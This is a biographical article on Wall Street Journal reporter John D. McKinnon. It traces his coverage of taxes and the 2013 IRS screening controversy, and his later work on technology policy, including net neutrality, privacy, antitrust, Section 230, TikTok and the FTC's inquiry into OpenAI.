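# John D. McKinnon: Wall Street Journal reporter on tax, the White House and technology policy

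## Florida, the Treasury, the White House and the tax beat, 1984 to 2015

John D. McKinnon is an American journalist who joined The Wall Street Journal in 1997 and its Washington bureau in November 1999. His beats at the Journal (the subjects or institutions he covered continuously) were the Treasury and the federal budget, then the White House, then taxes. By 2016 he had moved to telecommunications and technology policy. Many of his stories name co-authors, so outsiders usually can't tell which of the reporting is his.

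The fullest record of his early career is *John McKinnon*, an undated biography that the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press published while he covered taxes. He earned a bachelor's degree in history at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, spent a year at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, and earned a law degree at Chapel Hill. His first newspaper job was at the News and Observer in Raleigh. From 1984 to 1992 he worked for the St. Petersburg Times in Tampa Bay and in Tallahassee, the state capital. He was also Tallahassee editor of the magazine Florida Trend and a writer and columnist for the Miami Herald, but the biography gives no dates for either job. The Journal hired him in 1997 for its Florida regional edition, and he again worked from Tallahassee.

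### Washington, 1999 to 2009

McKinnon's first Washington beat, which he held until late 2004, was the Treasury and the budget. The federal budget went from surplus to deficit during those years. In 2001 the Congressional Budget Office projected a $172 billion surplus for fiscal year 2003. A year later it projected a $145 billion deficit, and the actual deficit was about $390 billion, according to *Deficits, Debts, and Growth*, a Levy Institute paper. The result was more than $560 billion worse than the first projection.

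He also covered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two federally chartered companies that buy home loans from lenders. Both chief executives lost their jobs in multibillion-dollar accounting scandals. Freddie Mac's Leland Brendsel lost his in 2003, after regulators accused the company of understating billions in profits, and Fannie Mae's Franklin Raines later lost his, according to CNNMoney's *The Fall of Fannie Mae* (2005). In November 2004, around the time McKinnon left the beat, Fannie Mae said it could not file its quarterly earnings because its auditor, KPMG, refused to sign off on them.

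Two large stories interrupted this work. The first was the recount of Florida's votes in the 2000 presidential election, for which the Journal sent him back to the state for six weeks. He was an obvious choice because he had spent years in Tallahassee. The dispute lasted 36 days, from the vote on November 7 to the Supreme Court's decision on December 12. An oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training gives an idea of the scale, describing a request for Republican attorneys in all 67 of the state's county electoral offices by eight in the morning. The second story was the attacks of September 11, 2001, and their aftermath, which he helped the paper cover.

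McKinnon covered the White House during George W. Bush's second term (January 2005 to January 2009). On November 11, 2008, a week after Barack Obama's election, he appeared on New York public radio as the Journal's White House correspondent to discuss the meeting between the outgoing and incoming presidents. WNYC's *John McKinnon appears in the following* lists the segment and the station's question to listeners about whether taxpayers should bail out the auto industry.

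### Taxes, and companies that moved abroad

McKinnon next covered tax and fiscal policy. In a story published on August 29, 2012, he and Scott Thurm counted ten American companies that had moved their place of incorporation abroad since 2009 or had announced plans to, according to Common Dreams (2012), a progressive news site that summarized the article the same day. One was Eaton, a manufacturer based in Cleveland.

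The maneuver is called an "inversion", and the way the United States then taxed companies gave them an incentive to do it. *Corporate Inversions*, a Tax Policy Center paper, lists three features of the tax system that worked together. The federal rate was 35 percent, higher than in most countries. The United States also taxed the foreign income of American multinationals, but only when they brought it home. And the law limited how far some multinationals could shift income out of the American tax base.

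A company that earned $100 of profit in a country with a 15 percent tax paid $15 there. If its parent was American, it owed the United States roughly another $20 when it brought the money home, to make up the difference to 35 percent. If its parent was foreign, it generally didn't owe the additional tax. A company could switch to a foreign parent without moving its factories or executives.

Reason's *Firms Flee the U.S. To Escape High Taxes* (2012) ran an excerpt without a byline the next day, evidently from the same story. It begins by reporting that more big companies were leaving despite a 2004 law that Congress had meant to curb such moves. Companies gave various reasons, including expansion into new markets, but tax bills were a primary concern, and a few worried that Washington would raise their taxes in a budget deal the following year. Common Dreams, summarizing the same reporting,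 wrote of "tax dodging practices", while Reason, a libertarian magazine, put "high taxes" in its headline. The excerpt itself is neutral between these readings, which is perhaps why both outlets could use it.

By August 2019 the Journal was reporting that such deals had gone out of fashion. Obama-era regulations had removed some of the benefit, and the 2017 tax law had cut the corporate rate from 35 percent to 21. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a liberal research group, excerpted the story as *Going Out of Style* (2019).

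### The IRS story of June 2013

McKinnon's story about how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) handled groups seeking tax exemption drew closer outside scrutiny than any of his other stories in these years.

Charities that are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not take part in election campaigns, but "social welfare" organizations exempt under section 501(c)(4) may, as long as campaigning is not their primary activity. IRS staff therefore had a legitimate reason to ask how political an applicant was, but there were problems with how they chose which applicants to ask.

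J. Russell George, then the Treasury inspector general for tax administration, explained the process to a congressional subcommittee on June 3, 2013, in testimony that Tax Notes published as *TIGTA Says IRS Targeting Allegations Were Substantiated* (2013). (TIGTA is the acronym of his office.) Applications went to a unit in Cincinnati, where screeners compared them with a list known as "Be On the Look Out", or BOLO. A match sent the file to a team of specialists. By June 2011 the criteria for political cases included:

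- the words "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12 Project" in the file
- a concern with government spending, government debt or taxes
- advocacy meant to "make America a better place to live"
- statements criticizing how the country was run

None of these measures campaign activity. They pick out names and opinions, and mostly conservative ones.

The specialists stopped work on the cases for 13 months while they waited for guidance from Washington. When they resumed in January 2012, they sent letters demanding more information within two or three weeks, in some cases after the IRS had left the application untouched for over a year. Some letters asked for donors' names. Of the 296 potential political cases George's auditors reviewed, the IRS had approved 108 and denied none as of December 17, 2012. Applicants had withdrawn 28, and 160 were still open, the oldest for 1,138 days.

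The affair became public on May 10, 2013, when Lois Lerner, the IRS official in charge of exempt organizations, admitted at a lawyers' meeting that the agency had used groups' names to select cases. George released his audit four days later. The acting commissioner, Steven Miller, lost his job, and Danny Werfel took over.

On Monday, June 24, Werfel released an interim report and announced that the IRS was suspending its screening lists. The same day, Democrats in Congress released IRS documents showing that the lists had also included the word "progressive". Most large newspapers led with the documents. The New York Times ran the headline "Documents Show Liberals in I.R.S. Dragnet", and the Los Angeles Times had a similar one. McKinnon's story in the Journal was headlined "IRS Halts Political Screening of Groups".

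David Cay Johnston criticized this two days later in the Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ minimizes the latest IRS news* (2013). Johnston had spent 13 years at The New York Times, taught tax law at Syracuse University and was president of Investigative Reporters & Editors. He called the Journal "a clear outlier". Its story opened with the suspension of the lists and added that "Democrats said liberal groups were among those targeted". It then returned to the tea-party groups, by then old news. Readers didn't learn until the fifth paragraph that there were documents and that "progressive" groups were in them.

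Johnston conceded that the documents may not have been available when McKinnon wrote the first version, in which case "Democrats said" was accurate. The Journal changed the opening sentence from "Democrats said" to "documents showed" on Monday evening and for Tuesday's print editions. But Johnston wrote that the paper never offered timing as an explanation, and that even the final version underplayed the news.

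Some evidence supports the charitable explanation. The Washington Free Beacon's *IRS Suspending Tea Party Targeting Techniques* quotes a Journal story with nearly the same opening sentence but no mention of liberal groups. Further down, according to the Free Beacon, the IRS reported finding other "inappropriate" criteria but did not at first detail them. The quoted story looks like a still earlier version of McKinnon's piece, although the Free Beacon names no author. If it is, the opening went through three forms in a day, each with a little more about the liberal groups than the last. That is consistent with facts arriving late, which would explain the weak first sentence and perhaps the structure too, since reporters often add new material to a running story without rebuilding it. It would not explain why nobody rebuilt the story for Tuesday's paper.

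Johnston separated the story from its author, calling McKinnon "a solid journalist" whose work had been on his must-read list for years. He wrote that he had called McKinnon because the tone and vague attribution were so unlike him. McKinnon referred the questions to the public relations staff of Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher, and called back with a name and number. The spokeswoman, Colleen Schwartz, would not make him available, even after Johnston offered to let her listen in, and the company had no comment. Without McKinnon's account, there is no way to know how much of the story's emphasis was his and how much was his editors'.

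The Columbia Journalism Review piece also credits McKinnon with "one important nugget". He had reported that Sander Levin, the senior Democrat on the House Ways and Means Committee, asked why the inspector general had looked only at the treatment of conservative groups. CNN's Dana Bash pursued the same question the next day. A spokesperson for George told her the audit had focused on conservatives because the Republican-led oversight committee had asked for that.

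### What the inspector general later found

The documents showed that "progressive" was on the lists, but not that progressive groups had received the same treatment as tea-party groups. *IRS scandal Q&A* (Fram, 2013), from the Associated Press, opened with the question of whether they had. George gave a first answer that same week in a letter the AP obtained, saying he had no evidence that the IRS had mishandled progressive groups' applications, according to the AP report in Columbia Gorge News.

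A longer answer came four years later in TIGTA's *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017). It traces the lists back to 2004 and counts 259 criteria that the IRS potentially used before it abolished them in June 2013. Most concerned matters such as fraud or links to terrorism. The auditors examined 17 in detail, including "Progressive".

That entry dates from October 2005, before the tea party existed. IRS staff had noticed applicants with "progressive" in their names who seemed to be forming a new political party while asking for charity status, which forbids campaigning. By January 2010 such cases had become so rare that a manager moved the entry to an archive tab. Later that year, when the Cincinnati office began gathering political cases, the coordinators of the tea-party group refused progressive ones and sent them back to the general pile.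 Progressive groups appeared on the political tracking sheet only after July 2011, when Lerner's office had the criteria broadened.

The auditors found 74 political cases connected with the term. They could confirm that the IRS had selected four of them because of the "Progressive" entry, all in 2005 and 2006. The IRS processed another 57 while the entry was on some version of its lists, but the auditors couldn't tell from the files whether it had played a part. Of these 61 groups, 53 got an answer in less than a year, and seven were asked questions of a kind TIGTA had already judged unnecessary. One of the four confirmed cases took 1,213 days. Five applications from other left-leaning groups, which the IRS selected under an "Occupy" entry after the Occupy Wall Street protests, took 710 days on average.

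These numbers are less reliable than they appear, because for 16 of the 17 criteria the IRS had kept no record of which cases it selected, and by the time of the interviews many employees had left or forgotten. TIGTA declined to rule on whether any of the 17 was appropriate, but it concluded in its *Agency Statement On Audit Report* (2017) that they had affected significantly fewer organizations than the criteria in the 2013 audit. A bipartisan Senate report of 2015 had similarly found that most of the groups the IRS set aside were conservative, but that it also flagged some on the left, and that some of those also faced long delays and improper questions.

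This evidence, which nobody had on June 24, 2013, weakens Johnston's statement that the IRS had marked progressive applications for scrutiny "just as" it had the tea party's. The Journal's emphasis on conservative groups was closer to the eventual finding than the Times's "dragnet". Johnston's complaint about placement still holds, because the documents were that day's news and McKinnon's readers had to go five paragraphs down to find them. When the 2017 audit came out, an NPR report carried by WBGO (2017) made the opposite error by reporting that the IRS had targeted "scores of groups" with words like "progressive" in their names. The auditors had been able to confirm four under that entry.

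## Technology policy from net neutrality to TikTok, 2016 to early 2023

By late summer 2016, McKinnon had moved from covering taxes to covering telecommunications and the internet. The Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, a nonprofit that summarizes communications news, keeps a list of his articles. Several from that year concern Tom Wheeler, the Democratic chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and, at times, internet service. Wheeler wanted cable companies to deliver their channels through apps so that customers could stop renting set-top boxes, a business worth $21 billion a year by some estimates. McKinnon reported that cable and media companies might still block the plan, and Wheeler never got it to a final vote. McKinnon also covered the government's plan to give up its oversight of Icann, the nonprofit that manages internet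 domain names. At the time, Icann was giving new business to its largest contractor, Verisign, but it denied any favoritism.

Every summary in the list appears under McKinnon's name alone, even when he had co-authors, so his exact byline is certain only for stories that other sites reproduced or quoted with the names attached.

### Net neutrality

After Donald Trump's election, the FCC came under Republican control. Its new chairman, Ajit Pai, opposed the net neutrality rules that Wheeler's commission had adopted in 2015, which required internet providers to treat all web traffic equally. *FCC chief Ajit Pai develops plans to roll back so-called net neutrality* (MacDailyNews, April 7, 2017) quoted a story in which McKinnon reported that Pai planned to undo the rules and leave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement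 with the Justice Department.

The plan depended on how the law classifies broadband. The FCC can closely regulate a "telecommunications service", such as a telephone line, as a common carrier that must serve all customers on equal terms, while an "information service" faces much lighter regulation. Wheeler's commission had classified broadband as a telecommunications service to give its rules a legal basis. But the FTC has no authority over common carriers, so the change also removed much of its oversight of broadband providers.

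Pai would return broadband to its earlier classification, which would remove the basis for the 2015 rules and restore the FTC's authority. According to the Benton Institute's summary of McKinnon's story, providers would pledge not to block traffic or sell faster delivery, and the FTC could pursue a provider that broke its pledge for deceiving customers. Critics of this handover pointed out that the FCC writes rules to prevent bad behavior, while the FTC acts after it has happened, a difference described in the Benton Institute's *Chairman Pai sees expanded role for FTC*.

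McKinnon relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but a Reuters report published by Fortune, *U.S. Net Neutrality Advocates Blast Pai's Effort to Reverse Rules* (2017), also described Pai outlining the same plan to trade groups. McKinnon's follow-up on April 10, *Fight Looms Over Planned Rollback of Net-Neutrality Rules* (2017), quoted Lawrence Spiwak, president of a conservative telecommunications think tank, predicting "another huge political firestorm".

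Most of McKinnon's report proved accurate. He had written that the FCC could begin as early as its May meeting, and it did. Inside Privacy's *FCC poised to release draft order on net neutrality overhaul* reported that in November Pai announced a December 14 vote on an order that would reclassify broadband and enlarge the FTC's role. The final order did not include the pledges and only required providers to disclose their practices, which left the FTC to enforce whatever promises a company chose to make.

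McKinnon also wrote about what repeal would permit, mainly "paid prioritization", in which a website pays a provider to carry its traffic faster or more reliably. According to the Benton Institute, he reported that this could bring customers better video from favored services but narrow their choices, and that even supporters of repeal conceded that some new services might not fit recent ideas of net neutrality.

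California then passed its own net neutrality rules. In the fall of 2018 McKinnon covered the Justice Department's lawsuit against them, filed almost immediately after Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill. Attorney General Jeff Sessions argued that the federal government, not the states, should oversee the internet. The FCC restored the federal rules in 2024, but an appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

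### Privacy

The same conflict between Washington and California held up a federal privacy law. No general federal law governed what companies could do with personal data. The FTC relied on its power to punish "unfair or deceptive" practices and on consent decrees, settlements in which a company promises to change its conduct and risks penalties if it doesn't. California passed a broad privacy law in 2018 that let consumers stop companies from selling their data.

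According to the Benton Institute, McKinnon reported in 2019 that prospects for a federal law were fading. Technology companies and their Republican allies wanted a national standard that would preempt, or override, state laws, including California's. The parties also disagreed about how far Washington should go in restraining the companies.

On June 12, 2019, McKinnon, Emily Glazer, Deepa Seetharaman and Jeff Horwitz reported in *Facebook Worries Emails Could Show Zuckerberg Knew of Questionable Privacy Practices* that Facebook had found emails that appeared to connect its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to questionable privacy practices. Facebook, which was under a consent decree from 2012, found the emails while responding to an FTC investigation concerning Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that worked on Trump's 2016 campaign and had improperly received the data of tens of millions of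 users. Unnamed sources said Facebook wanted a quick settlement partly because it feared the emails would look bad in public.

The reporters acknowledge in the article that they had not seen the emails. The full text, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star (2019) ran under license, contains one detailed example. In April 2012 Zuckerberg asked employees about an app that claimed to hold a database on tens of millions of Facebook users and could display their information whatever their privacy settings. He asked whether this was possible and whether Facebook should stop it. An employee answered that it was possible, that many developers did it, and that the matter was complicated. Nobody in the exchange proposed finding out how many other apps were doing the same. Facebook eventually suspended the app.

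This example is weaker evidence than the headline might suggest. The exchange took place after the FTC announced the decree but before it took effect, so the app's stockpiling of data could not yet have breached it. The reporters explained this and added that they couldn't determine whether any of the emails revealed a violation.

Facebook first replied that it had cooperated fully and handed over tens of thousands of documents. After publication it went further and said that neither Zuckerberg nor any other employee had "knowingly" violated the decree, and that no emails indicated otherwise. This contradicts little of the article, because the sources had described executives who failed to make compliance a priority, which is a lesser charge than a knowing violation. Facebook's shares were down 1.8 percent early that afternoon, according to Insurance Journal's *Emails Suggest CEO Zuckerberg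 Aware of Facebook's Privacy Faults, WSJ Reports* (2019).

In July the FTC fined Facebook a record $5 billion, the top of the range the company had told investors to expect. McKinnon and his colleagues had reported that FTC officials were debating whether to name Zuckerberg personally in the complaint, but the agency did not name him.

Three years later Congress came closer to passing a privacy law, and McKinnon reported that a bipartisan bill had gained momentum at a House hearing on June 14, 2022. Meanwhile, the FTC prepared to write its own rules. McKinnon reported that it would start as soon as August 11. The commissioners voted 3 to 2 along party lines to begin that day, according to Mayer Brown's *US FTC Launches Rulemaking on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Practices* (2022).

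The vote produced only a request for public comment, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022). McKinnon reported that it covered algorithms that manipulate people, poor protection against hackers, and platforms that might be addictive to children, according to a summary by the Benton Institute. *FTC Launches National Privacy Rulemaking* (2022), a law firm's alert, pointed out that any rule had to rest on the commission's existing power over unfair or deceptive practices.

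It also had to go through a slow procedure known as "Mag-Moss", after the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975. Kelley Drye's *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking* argued that such a broad opening made a rule unlikely anytime soon, and McKinnon had also warned that it could take years. The House bill died in January 2023, and the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, left in 2025 without proposing a rule.

### Antitrust

The FTC and the Justice Department both enforce antitrust law, so they have to agree on which of them will investigate a given company. In early June 2019 the Journal reported that they had reached such an agreement for the four largest technology companies, under which the FTC would handle Facebook and Amazon and the Justice Department would handle Google and Apple. The Benton Institute lists the story as McKinnon's. Slashdot's *FTC Gets Jurisdiction for Possible Facebook Antitrust Probe* reproduced its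 opening, which attributes the news to people familiar with the matter. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The looming antitrust battle facing big tech* (2019) noted that the Washington Post had similar information and wrote that regulators were "quietly divvying up" the companies.

The agreement soon came under strain. By September McKinnon was reporting "bad blood" between the agencies. He also reported that one had sent the other a letter, which he compared to a brushback pitch, a baseball thrown close to a batter as a warning. Later that month McLaughlin (2019) reported in Bloomberg's *AG Barr Seeks DOJ Facebook Antitrust Probe* that the Justice Department intended to investigate Facebook even though the FTC was already doing so.

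The lawsuits followed the original division. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020 and Apple in 2024, while the FTC sued Facebook in 2020 and Amazon in 2023. Another of McKinnon's stories from unnamed sources, in August 2019, reported that the FTC was examining whether Facebook had bought young companies to remove potential rivals, and had contacted founders who sold to it, according to Competition Policy International's *US Facebook antitrust inquiry by the FTC focuses on acquisitions*. The FTC's eventual suit centered on the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The Justice Department won its search case against Google in 2024, and the FTC lost against Facebook, by then called Meta, in November 2025.

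In the fall of 2020, McKinnon reported that Texas could sue Google over online advertising within weeks. Texas and nine other states sued that December. They alleged that Facebook had threatened Google's dominance in advertising until the two companies made a deal in September 2018, in which Facebook agreed not to compete with Google's advertising tools in return for special treatment.

According to the Benton Institute, another story drew on an unredacted draft of the lawsuit, in which the states alleged that Google and Facebook had agreed to "cooperate and assist one another" if anyone investigated their deal. The draft is better evidence of what the states alleged than an unnamed source would be, but it doesn't prove the allegation. In 2022 a federal judge dismissed the claim that the two companies had conspired but let much of the rest of the case proceed.

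The House Judiciary Committee took up six antitrust bills on June 23, 2021. McKinnon covered the session in The Wall Street Journal's *Google, Facebook Pressure Falls Short as Antitrust Measures Advance in House Committee* (2021), relying on public votes and statements. The committee voted 24 to 20 for the central bill, which would have barred the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. It voted 25 to 19 for another that would have made these platforms let users take their data elsewhere and communicate with people on rival services. The committee approved five bills over 19 hours and a sixth after a recess, according to Clifford Chance's *House Judiciary Committee Passes Six Antitrust Bills Targeting Tech Platforms* (2021).

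The article gives the companies a lot of space. Mark Isakowitz, Google's vice president for government affairs, said that for American consumers the bills would "break many of their favorite services". Apple objected that letting people install iPhone apps from outside its App Store would threaten their privacy and expose them to ransomware. Some lawmakers suggested that Microsoft had lobbied to escape the bills, which the company denied. Other objections had little to do with the companies' interests. Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, feared that the FTC would gain the power to impose its own political agenda.

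McKinnon wrote that the more ambitious bills had poor odds, and he was right. Congress left the platform bills out of its December 2022 year-end spending bill but kept higher filing fees for large mergers, according to CNBC's *TikTok banned on government devices under spending bill passed by Congress* (2022).

### Section 230 and claims of political bias

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, because a site cannot "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of someone else's material. It also protects sites from liability when they remove material in good faith. Republicans who believed that technology companies were suppressing conservative views objected mainly to this protection for removing material.

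On September 20, 2018, McKinnon and Douglas MacMillan described internal Google emails in *Google Workers Discussed Tweaking Search Function to Counter Travel Ban*. The emails were from January 29, 2017, two days after Trump restricted travel from several majority-Muslim countries. An employee in search marketing had compiled ideas for using search to show people where to donate and how to help immigrants. Some proposals aimed to "actively counter" results that the employees considered prejudiced against Muslims or Hispanics. Another involved Highlights, an experiment that let prominent people post text directly into search results.

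The Journal had reviewed the emails, so this story had a firmer basis than the one about Zuckerberg. The emails were leaked, and the Fox News host Tucker Carlson obtained them the same day, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Google Employees Debated Tweaking Search Results to Counter Trump Travel Ban*. They also showed some internal resistance. One public-affairs executive asked "how partisan we want to be" and whether Google would open Highlights to groups that supported the ban.

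Google called the emails "just a brainstorm of ideas, none of which were ever implemented", and said it had never manipulated results to promote a political ideology. Arab News' *Google staff discussed ways to fight Trump travel ban* (2018) carried much of the same reply. None of the emails the Journal quoted shows a change to search results. The Journal put Google's denial directly under the headline, whereas readers of the 2013 IRS story had to wait five paragraphs for the other side's evidence. Laursen (2018), in *Google Just Keeps Giving Trump More Ammo Against Big Tech*, was more skeptical of Google's denial, noting that the European Union had fined the company for manipulating search results about its own products.

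McKinnon also reported the Federal Election Commission's dismissal of a bias complaint that Republican committees filed in 2022. The committees had alleged that Gmail sent far more of their fundraising emails to spam than of Democrats', and that this amounted to an unreported campaign contribution.

In May 2020 Twitter attached fact-checking notices to two of Trump's tweets about voting by mail. Within days McKinnon and Rebecca Ballhaus described a draft executive order in response, citing unnamed people familiar with it, in the Wall Street Journal's *Trump Draft Order Could Seek to Limit Protections for Social-Media Companies* (2020). Under the draft, the Commerce Department would ask the FCC to clarify the scope of Section 230, aiming to deny protection to companies that removed users or posts without a fair hearing or for reasons outside their terms of service. The FTC could also act against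 a company that restricted speech in ways its terms did not fully disclose, using the same power over deceptive practices that Pai had wanted to rely on for net neutrality.

Brody, Parker and Newcomer (2020) based *Still fuming over a fact-checked tweet* on a copy of the draft order that Bloomberg had obtained, which supports the Journal's account. Trump signed the order on May 28. In a follow-up by McKinnon and Ballhaus, Twitter called it "reactionary and politicized", and Facebook said that limiting Section 230 would "restrict more speech online, not less". KFF Health News' *Trump's Executive Order On Social Media Legal Protections* collected these replies and a New York Times analysis with a related point, that without Section 230's protection companies would have more reason to take down risky messages like Trump's. The FCC never adopted a rule, and President Biden revoked the order in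 2021.

Section 230 then reached the Supreme Court. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, whom Islamic State terrorists killed in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had aided the group by recommending its videos. They accepted that Section 230 covers videos users post, but said a recommendation is YouTube's own speech. Fox Business ran a January 2023 story on Google's reply, *Google says Supreme Court ruling could potentially upend the internet*, without a byline, but the Benton Institute lists it as McKinnon's. The story relies on public court filings.

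Google, which owns YouTube, argued that recommending videos by algorithm is not meaningfully different from ranking search results, so a ruling against recommendations would also threaten search. It predicted that large sites would then block more controversial speech, while smaller ones might stop filtering to avoid liability for what they screened. Howe (2023) reported in *Not, like, the nine greatest experts on the internet* that the justices seemed wary of a broad ruling at the argument on February 21. In May the Court resolved the case without deciding what Section 230 covers.

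### TikTok

The December 2022 spending bill omitted the antitrust measures but banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from federal government devices. McKinnon covered both the ban and the omissions when lawmakers released the text. Biden signed the bill on December 29, and the government had up to 60 days to write guidelines for applying the ban, according to Michigan Public (2022). The ban did not apply to the personal phones of the app's 100 million American users.

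On March 15, 2023, McKinnon reported that the Biden administration was demanding that TikTok's Chinese owners sell their stakes or face a possible national ban of the app. The blog Daring Fireball (2023) quoted the story under his sole byline. The demand came from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a Treasury-led group of federal departments that reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. The committee had been negotiating with TikTok for more than two years over safeguards that might let the app keep operating under its owner, ByteDance. Officials feared that China could use its security laws to make ByteDance hand over Americans' data, though no evidence had emerged that this had happened.

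McKinnon again relied on unnamed sources, but confirmation came within hours. TikTok acknowledged that evening that the committee had contacted it, and it did not dispute the Journal's report (Fung, 2023, *Biden administration demands TikTok's Chinese owners spin off their share*). Axios confirmed the report with its own source (*U.S. tells TikTok owners to sell app or face a ban*, 2023).

TikTok's spokesperson, Maureen Shanahan, argued that "divestment doesn't solve the problem", because a new owner would face no new limits on where data could go. The company preferred its own plan, which involved storing American users' data with the US company Oracle under outside monitoring. Harry Broadman, a former official of the committee, told CNN that the demand for a sale might end the discussion or be only one part of what the government wanted, and that outsiders could hardly know. Congress passed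 a law requiring a sale in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A year later, a joint venture in which ByteDance keeps a minority stake took over the American app.

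## Artificial intelligence on the technology policy beat

McKinnon was writing about artificial intelligence (AI) well before ChatGPT. In early February 2019 he reported that President Trump was preparing executive orders to speed the development of AI and 5G mobile networks. According to the Benton Institute, which lists the story under his name, he described an "ambitious plan to ramp up the government's role" in these two areas of competition with China.

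His sources were administration officials, most of them apparently unnamed. Michael Kratsios, the top White House aide on technology policy, said on the record that the plan would keep American innovation "the envy of the world for generations to come". *Trump preparing plan to boost AI, 5G technology*, a summary by the cell tower company Crown Castle, quotes this statement and adds that officials wanted a secure supply chain for 5G. There was talk of encouraging new American manufacturers and helping potential suppliers from Japan and Korea. China's Huawei was then the largest maker of network equipment, and the United States had no comparable manufacturer.

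On February 6, the day after Trump's State of the Union address, a White House official promised "executive action" in the coming weeks on AI, 5G, quantum computing and advanced manufacturing. The official gave no details, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House to take action on 5G, AI*, which also cited the Journal's report.

Trump signed the AI order on February 11. It launched the American AI Initiative, a strategy for promoting AI research, development and use across the government. *New Executive Order Drives Federal AI Strategy* (2019), a law firm's summary, noted that much of the order's effect would depend on how agencies carried it out.

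McKinnon was therefore right that an order was coming, and he wasn't alone in linking it to China. In *Trump to lay out an AI plan*, written for Axios, Waddell (2019) described it as the apparent start of an American answer to the program Beijing had launched two years earlier. But Waddell also wrote that the order was "light on details" and came with no resources. "Ambitious" was a generous description, at least of the AI part, and probably came partly from officials describing their own plan.

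Two of McKinnon's 2022 stories dealt with subjects close to AI. One covered a Senate vote of 64 to 32 to advance $280 billion in subsidies and research funding for semiconductors and other advanced technology, which was meant to make the United States more competitive, according to the Benton Institute's summary. The other covered the FTC's plan for privacy rules, where the concerns included the widespread use of algorithms to manipulate and exploit data. The stories seem to differ because of the institutions he was covering, since the White House and Congress were trying to help an industry compete and the FTC's job was to protect that industry's customers.

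### ChatGPT and the FTC

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI became a subject for regulators as well as research budget planners. On July 13, 2023, the Washington Post reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and published the agency's letter to the company. The Journal confirmed the report the same day, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT creator OpenAI under investigation by FTC*.

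It isn't clear whether McKinnon wrote the Journal's story. A reprint of its opening, titled *ChatGPT comes under investigation by Federal Trade Commission*, has no byline. McKinnon had covered the FTC for years, so he is a plausible author, but so is his colleague Ryan Tracy, who also covered technology policy in the Washington bureau. They may have written it together.

The story's sourcing seems to have improved during the day. PYMNTS (2023), a payments news site, summarized a version that cited one unnamed source. The reprinted opening cites a "civil subpoena" that became public that Thursday, so it probably comes from a later version.

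The document was a civil investigative demand, which the law firm Foley & Lardner described as "basically a subpoena". The FTC can use one to require documents, written answers or testimony before accusing anyone of anything. A company can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The demand to OpenAI was 20 pages long, with 49 questions and requests for 17 categories of documents.

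Its most novel subject was false statements about real people. A chatbot writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce a fluent but invented accusation against someone. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices that risked harming consumers, including by damaging their reputations. Michigan Public's *FTC investigating ChatGPT over potential consumer harm* (2023), an NPR report, also led with this question.

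The case would have been hard to bring because the FTC would have had to apply a law about how businesses treat consumers to damaged reputations. People whose reputations have suffered usually sue for defamation themselves, and someone falsely accused in a ChatGPT answer may never have used ChatGPT.

Data security was more familiar to the FTC, which had brought dozens of cases against companies that failed to protect personal information. The inquiry covered a bug, disclosed by OpenAI in March 2023, that had exposed information about users' chats and payments. (PYMNTS misdated the disclosure to 2020.) The FTC was also investigating whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law by collecting public data from the internet, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. It asked OpenAI for details of its technology, products, customers and privacy safeguards.

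Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the request had begun with a leak but said the company would cooperate. The Journal opened its story by calling the inquiry "a potential legal threat", a fair description of a demand for information that might lead to a case.

No charge or settlement is publicly known to have followed. By August 2024 the investigation had "lagged" for over a year, according to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation in the United States. Yet the paper describes the FTC under Lina Khan as very active, having issued guidance to AI companies, made it easier to open AI investigations and gathered information from several other developers. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

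### Later coverage and the Washington bureau

The Journal laid off Tracy, who had covered technology policy since 2019, on February 1, 2024. Roush (2024), in *Tech policy reporter Tracy among the WSJ layoffs*, listed antitrust legislation, online speech, privacy, lobbying and AI among Tracy's topics. These topics overlap so much with McKinnon's work that the subject of an unsigned copy of a Journal story is weak evidence of which of them wrote it.

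McKinnon's part in the Journal's later AI coverage is uncertain. He has no confirmed byline on AI bills in Congress, AI in political advertising and robocalls, chatbots used by children, lobbying by AI companies, or the effort to override state AI laws, which repeated the disputes over net neutrality and privacy that he had covered. He may still have covered these subjects, because the newest stories in the Benton Institute's list are from January 2023, and the list omits his report that March on the demand for TikTok's sale.

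In the stories that can be credited to him, McKinnon covers AI and related technology as a matter of competition with China or of consumer protection. The competition with China involved security, at least in the concern over who would supply 5G equipment. None of the stories is about the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the 2019 AI story predates most of the political debate about that. McKinnon has made no known public statement of his views on AI.

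It is also unclear whether he still works for the Journal or covers technology policy. Roush's report on the 2024 layoffs does not mention him.
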